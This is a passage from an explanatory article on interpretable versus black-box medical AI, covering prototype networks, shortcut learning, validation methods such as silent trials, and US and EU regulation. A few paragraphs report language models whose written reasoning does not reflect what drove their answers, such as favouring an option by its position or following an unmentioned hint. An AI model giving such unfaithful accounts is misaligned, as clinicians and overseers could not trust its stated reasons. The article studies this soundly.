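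Barnett and colleagues suggest that the black box may have gained accuracy from confounders, such as breast density, which can reveal a patient's age. But age is a real risk factor for breast cancer, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake.

Prototypes alone did not prevent shortcuts. In a standard prototype network, only 51% of the most strongly matching area lay inside the lesion. Adding a penalty for matches outside the regions that radiologists had marked raised this share to 94%. This required detailed markings of the mass's edge on only 30 images and a simple box around every mass.

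The explanation is faithful in that the similarity scores do produce the output, but it is less clear what the network treats as similar. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, notes that a high score does not reveal whether colour or shape mattered. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially designed noise or JPEG compression artefacts could mislead a prototype network. If two hospitals compress their images differently, a mammogram could match an earlier case partly because both came from the same hospital.

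People may also judge similarity differently from the network. *HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate how similar the regions matched by a related model, ProtoTree, looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores. The images were not medical, and radiologists might agree more closely with a network trained on mammograms.

Researchers can investigate a match between an image patch and a prototype by changing one property of the patch, such as its brightness, and checking whether the similarity remains high. Few medical studies have tested such explanations. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed in detail 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 offered explicit explanations based on image parts or cases, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

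### Training a network where to look

The penalty that Barnett and colleagues used can also guide an ordinary network. This does not make the network readable, but it may bring the evidence it uses closer to a clinician's. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, made a heatmap for each chest X-ray during training and added this penalty to the loss:

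max(0, heat outside the lungs − heat inside the lungs)

The penalty is 0.2 if 60% of the heat lies outside the lungs and 40% inside, and zero if at least half lies inside.

With this and a further penalty, the F1 score of a network with CheXNet's 121-layer design rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so this result does not establish that the network would do better at a new hospital. The researchers also appear to have added altered copies of some X-rays before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so versions of the same X-ray could have been in both.

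Software generated the lung outlines, which made them easy to produce, but they mark the whole lung rather than the disease. A network could therefore avoid the penalty while relying on a chest drain or the overall brightness of the lungs. Each cell of a network's last feature map also combines information from a wide area, so heatmap highlighting inside the lungs may partly reflect something outside them.

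Batchuluun and colleagues recognise that a network can use the right part of an image for the wrong reason, so they add another penalty. They blur the lungs, shuffle pieces of them and halve their brightness, and the penalty grows if one of these changes affects the output much more than the others. This discourages dependence on a single cue, but there is no medical reason why texture, shape and brightness should matter equally for every disease.

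Radiologists' eye movements can guide a model without anyone drawing outlines. An earlier paper by Batchuluun and colleagues describes two networks. GazeGNN combines gaze recordings with the X-ray, and the other network learns to predict salient regions while it learns the diagnosis. A gaze recording shows where a radiologist looked but not what the radiologist concluded there. It may also miss the rapid first impression that experts rely on.

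Any method that restricts a network to the regions clinicians use could remove a useful signal. For example, the fine detail outside the marked regions in Makino and colleagues' breast-screening experiment might reflect early disease, and such a method could make a network less likely to use it.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require specifying a region. It trains a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut, then trains a "student" on the full collection while encouraging the student's layers to make predictions similar to the teacher's. In many of the experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. Someone still has to assemble the clean set, and the student is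 still a black box.

### Does readability still cost accuracy?

The answer differs between tabular data, images and text. The table gives AUCs for a readable model and the best black box in the same comparison:

| Task | Year | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, tabular data | 2015 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days, tabular data | 2015 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
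| Edge of a breast mass, mammograms | 2021 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Cancer in a breast mass, mammograms | 2021 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Six labels, chest X-rays | 2026 | 0.797 | 0.683 |

For tabular data, Caruana and colleagues found almost no gap, even with nearly 4,000 features. They left the neural networks from the 1990s out of their pneumonia comparison. Those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset, which would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model. These results predate newer black-box methods for tabular data, so they do not rule out a gap today.

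The evidence on images is weaker. The mammogram tests were small, and the concept bottleneck's large advantage in the 2026 chest X-ray study was probably due more to a weak black box in the comparison than to the bottleneck itself. A convincing test would compare a readable model with the strongest available black box on images from other hospitals. Developers would also have to check the readable model for leakage, because a concept bottleneck may get some of its accuracy from information that a reader cannot see.

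None of these comparisons covers language models, whose open-ended answers do not fit a fixed list of concepts or prototypes. A chain of thought resembles a bottleneck because it comes between the case and the answer, but the model can still use the original case when it answers. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, most models did about as well on exam questions when researchers damaged the written reasoning. Developers could create a real bottleneck by having one model write down the findings and another make the diagnosis from that text alone. A doctor could then correct a finding and see whether the diagnosis changed. Developers would need to measure how much accuracy this loses and test whether the wording of the findings reveals the first model's diagnosis.

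## Is thorough testing enough without an explanation?

The evidence that readable models work well comes mainly from tabular data. For scans and free text, a hospital may have to choose between a black-box model and no model. Some philosophers and doctors argue that the hospital can safely use the black-box model if thorough testing shows that it works.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

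Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients benefited because doctors acted on evidence that the drugs worked, without waiting for an explanation.

Theories have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and nearby muscle and lymph nodes, because they expected that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people developed lung cancer than in the comparison group.

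Engineers can justify a bridge's design from theory because physics describes loads and materials almost completely. Medical theory has many more gaps. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most had a plausible rationale. If a good explanation is such a poor predictor of whether a drug will work, it seems odd to require one before using a diagnostic model. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it will miss some diagnoses it could have made.

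Philosophers call this position reliabilism, because it bases trust on how reliably a process gives right answers. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote compares it with post-hoc explanation and inherently interpretable models, and prefers the last. In Grote's view, opacity matters to the extent that it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it. Reliabilists can accept that standard and reply that both the performance and the decisions can be tested.

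The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is a good example of such testing. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a deep learning system selected which mammograms needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly increased. Nobody had to understand how the system computed its scores. The marks may have helped the radiologists, though, so the trial does not show that a score alone would have worked as well.

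On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective accurately reflected its data. The danger came from using the model to decide who could go home, a task nobody had tested it for. A regulator could therefore approve a model for a specific task, much as it approves a drug for a specific disease.

A readable model still had an advantage here, because doctors could recognise the danger from the rule alone. A trial would have revealed it only if doctors had sent some patients with asthma home.

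The comparison with drugs has a further weakness. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's input depends on the scanner, the software and local habits, and the developer may update the model. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while most tests of diagnostic models measure agreement with a label, though MASAI is closer to a drug trial.

### Two arguments against explaining single outputs

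Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known medical case for validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanations cannot support decisions about individual patients. Even the brightest part of a heatmap contains both relevant and irrelevant information, so clinicians have to guess which information the model used, and they tend to assume it used what they would have. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but they want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation for decisions about patients.

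Validation can give doctors a model's error rate for similar patients, such as missing one pneumonia in ten, but like an explanation, it cannot show whether the model is right about a particular patient. Doctors can weigh that error rate against other evidence, whereas nobody usually knows how often a particular heatmap misleads.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm that imitates the original model's outputs, so a doctor who studies it learns about the imitation rather than the model. Hatherley and colleagues report that Babic's team calls such explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they provide "ersatz". Babic's team wants regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, including how a model performs when its intended users work with it. Rudin also objects to imitations,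 but concludes that developers should build readable models.

The criticism that explanations give false understanding applies more to LIME, which imitates the classifier with a separate, simpler model, than to experiments on the classifier itself. For example, removing a chest drain from an X-ray image and rerunning the classifier shows how it responds to the change.

### What an approximate explanation can still do

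Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. They defend three benefits.

The first is functional understanding, which here means being able to predict how changing the input will change the output. A doctor who knows that a sepsis model responds strongly to heart rate can discount a high score for a patient whose heart is racing from anxiety. Scientists also learn from simplified models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's predictions of how a model would respond, but the participants were not doctors judging patients.

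The second benefit is accuracy. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists identified lung lesions on chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the black-box model's output alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other trials have found little or no benefit from heatmaps, so a hospital would need to test whether they help with its own software.

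Third, a doctor who follows a model's advice may have to justify the decision to a colleague or a patient. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining a post-hoc explanation with information about who built the model, what data they used, how reliable it is and where it fails. Most of that information comes from testing and documentation, so it would support the decision even without the explanation.

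They also acknowledge a problem with reasons that are good but not genuine. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but is worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. A heatmap misleads in the same way if it attributes the model's score to a shadow in the lung when the model used a metal letter. If the shadow clears after treatment, the doctor will expect the score to fall, and it may not.

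A separate argument concerns whether doctors will use a black box at all. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2024) responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models may be a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and this gives designers a reason to build one. Some invented figures show how that could benefit patients. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 90% and a readable model in 88%. If doctors follow the black box in half of all cases, chosen at random, and the readable model in 90%, their accuracy is

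0.5 · 90% + 0.5 · 80% = 85% with the black box

0.9 · 88% + 0.1 · 80% = 87.2% with the readable model

The argument depends on how doctors behave, which can change with training and experience. Doctors' preferences are also a poor guide to whether explanations help. In the trial by Kayser and colleagues, doctors and medical students liked written explanations best, although these made them more likely to accept some wrong advice.

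Like the critics, Hatherley and colleagues want careful training for clinicians and detailed monitoring of models after release. The two sides disagree about whether explanations add anything useful to the evidence from testing and monitoring.

### What a patient needs in order to object

A patient may want to challenge a diagnosis even if the model behind it is accurate on average. The philosophers Ploug and Holm have developed this idea into a right to contest AI diagnoses. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they argue that patients need access to information about how the system uses their data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and health professionals.

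Suppose a model rates a woman's breast lump as low risk and her doctor decides against a biopsy. She might discover that the model never received her earlier scan, that it misses more cancers in dense breasts like hers, or that her doctor did not examine the images independently. Each is a reason to reconsider the biopsy decision, and she could discover any of them without knowing how the network computed its rating.

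Good documentation and testing can therefore support much of a patient's case, but they do not show whether the model was wrong this time. To check that, the hospital could correct any faulty data and rerun the model, or ask a doctor who has not seen the output to assess the patient. A faithful explanation would also help by showing, for example, that the low score depended on an old scar. A rationalisation could do harm, because the patient might dispute a reason that played no part in the result.

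Patients also have an interest in being able to contest a decision, which is separate from their interest in its accuracy. A hospital could use the most accurate model available and still treat patients badly if they could not find errors in their own records or learn who was responsible for the decision.

### Doctors' reasons can be rationalisations too

Defenders of black boxes often point out that human experts cannot fully explain themselves either. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair much more often than the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

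Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own thinking. Outsiders who had only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. Similarly, the language models that Turpin and colleagues tested favoured an answer because of its position in the list but justified it on other grounds.

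Later psychologists narrowed that conclusion. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to, especially if they speak while they work. Reports become less reliable when people have to explain their behaviour afterwards. In a 2014 review, Newell and Shanks argued that shoppers in the stockings experiment probably examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one. A shopper who said the last pair seemed better made could have been correctly reporting the immediate reason for the choice, even though position had influenced it indirectly.

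A radiologist's first impression of an X-ray probably forms too quickly for the radiologist to observe how. Working through a list of possible diagnoses is closer to thinking aloud. A doctor's account of that process may be incomplete, but not all such accounts are made up afterwards.

Even if doctors were no better than models at explaining themselves, their colleagues could still often predict what they will notice and where they will go wrong, because doctors share a long training and a body of knowledge about disease. A network trained on the same X-rays may respond to how a hospital compresses its image files, which no radiologist would think to ask about.

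A colleague can also ask a doctor whether the diagnosis would stand if the patient had no fever, then check the answer against how the doctor treats the next similar patient without one. A language model can answer the same question, but its answer is more generated text and may not match what the model would do. Removing the fever from the case and running the model again is a better test.

Doctors can lose their licence or face a lawsuit over their decisions, which gives them a reason to check their judgement and admit doubt. Nobody can discipline a network, so responsibility has to fall on the developer, the hospital or the clinician. The clinician may be blamed for an error that nobody could have seen in the output.

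Testing is a much stronger tool for models than for doctors. Researchers can run the same model on 10,000 cases, edit one detail in each and repeat the experiment the next day, whereas a doctor would get tired or remember the cases. Testing also matters more for models, because a fault in a widely sold model recurs in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's fault affects only that doctor's patients.

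### What each kind of test can catch

External validation can contradict a developer's own figures. Epic, whose software manages medical records at many US hospitals, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Many hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The low AUC showed that the model performed badly in Michigan, but it did not identify the cause.

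**Subgroup analysis** tests a model on separate groups of patients to find weaknesses that an average hides. The groups need not be demographic. To study chest drains as a cue for a collapsed lung, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split the patients in a large X-ray collection by whether they already had a drain. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

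Small subgroups limit what testing can show. Dividing patients by four age bands, two sexes, five racial groups and three scanners makes 120 groups, so even 2,400 patients with the disease would average only 20 per group. If a model detects 18 of those 20 cases, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

**Controlled edits** change one detail of a case and leave the rest alone. Nauta and colleagues exposed a shortcut this way by inserting coloured patches beside skin cancers. Edits can also provide some reassurance. If testers swap the metal letter on n X-rays and the diagnosis never changes, they can be 95% confident that the swap would change fewer than about 3/n of the diagnoses on similar images. With 300 X-rays, the limit is 1%.

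Editing an image and checking whether the model's output changes shows something about what the model uses, which is part of what an explanation should provide. This test needs no access to the network's internals, and it doesn't give clinicians a plausible but possibly wrong account of the model's reasoning. But someone has to choose the edit, and a clumsy one may change the output merely because the edited image is unlike the training images.

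A silent trial runs the model on current patients without showing its output to the staff. Kwong and colleagues described one in 2022 for a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an obstruction is causing an infant's swollen kidney. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50, no better than guessing, when the silent trial began. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients.

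No patient was at risk from the early failure, because no doctor had seen the predictions. For the same reason, a silent trial cannot detect automation bias or measure whether the model helps patients. Both require a trial in which clinicians see the output, preferably with random assignment, as in MASAI.

**Monitoring after release** is meant to catch changes that earlier tests could not have included. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and caused false alerts. Wong and colleagues later found that, across 24 US hospitals using the Epic sepsis model, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day more than doubled when the pandemic began.

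A rise in alerts may mean that the model is getting worse or that more patients are seriously ill. Accuracy is harder to monitor because the correct diagnosis may take months to emerge. A useful model can also lower its own measured accuracy. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will count as a false alarm even though it helped.

### A shortcut that every test site shares

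All five methods can miss a cue that works everywhere the model is tested. In the earlier invented example, a collapsed-lung classifier found 84% of cases overall but only 40% of those without a chest drain. If ten hospitals each test it on 100 patients with the condition, 80 of whom have a drain, it will find about 84% of cases at every hospital.

More data would narrow the plausible range for overall sensitivity from about 76–90% with 100 patients to 82–86% with all 1,000, but the hospitals still wouldn't know that the model misses most untreated patients. If a hospital started using the classifier in its emergency department, where patients have not yet had a drain inserted, sensitivity would fall to 40%.

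The Epic sepsis model similarly seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected the illness. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, which enter the patient's record. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues retested the model at Michigan, leaving out predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness. The remaining predictions were about as good as guessing. Doctors everywhere place such orders, so testing at more hospitals would not have exposed the problem unless researchers had also left out the later predictions.

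Testing can miss faulty labels in the same way. The cost-prediction program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have looked accurate at any hospital that checked its predictions against costs.

Once someone suspects the drain, they can easily test for its effect by separating the patients who have one or by removing it from the image. Suspecting it in the first place is harder, though doctors may do so from experience, and an imperfect explanation can also suggest the idea. One radiologist suspected a chest tube after viewing the altered X-rays that Cohen and colleagues generated. Explanations and tests may both miss cues that experts cannot see or name, such as the traces of race in X-rays.

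### What US law requires

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program at all. A law of 2016 excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, interprets the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

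1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

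The conditions divide the models in clinical use in a way that has little to do with how opaque they are:

| Software | Treated as a device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for chest X-rays | Yes | It analyses medical images |
| Program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms and blood results | Not necessarily | The doctor may be able to review the basis |
| The same program for patients | Yes | The exclusion covers only health professionals |
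| Program for an urgent decision | Yes | The professional is unlikely to have time for a review |

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the program's purpose, inputs, general method, data and validation results. It also recommends that the program point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA links the time limit to automation bias, which grows when people have to act quickly. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

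The condition is hard to apply to a language model's written reasons. A doctor can check whether the reasons support the diagnosis, and in that sense can review a basis for it. But if the model followed a hint in a referral letter and did not mention it in its reasons, the doctor has not reviewed what produced the recommendation. Much of the information that the FDA recommends, such as the data and the validation results, describes the program as a whole and cannot reveal such an omission.

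US regulators authorise software that counts as a device based on evidence of safety and effectiveness, and they do not require developers to make the model explainable. US law is therefore closer to the reliabilist position for image classifiers, which count as devices, than for programs that avoid device regulation.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

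Neither article requires a developer to explain every output faithfully. A hospital could meet much of its oversight duty with good test results, clear instructions and trained staff.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose scan was read by AI would usually have no right to an explanation under this article, although other laws may provide one.

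None of the high-risk duties applies to diagnostic devices yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force and postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date, originally August 2027, covers medical devices.

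The delay was partly due to a shortage of technical standards, which turn the Act's general duties into requirements that a developer can check. By October 2026, the European Parliament timeline listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the new duties apply, developers must still meet existing device regulations, which require clinical evidence.

The duties may change again before 2028. During the negotiations, the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that member states preferred to keep both sets of rules in parallel and prevailed. But in December 2025 the European Commission had already proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and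 IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains.

Critics fear that this would weaken the protections. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International opposed a similar change to the AI Act in March, arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with an interest in independent inspections, has warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The Parliament's health committee has nevertheless kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote on the revision in December 2026. Member states must also agree to the final text.
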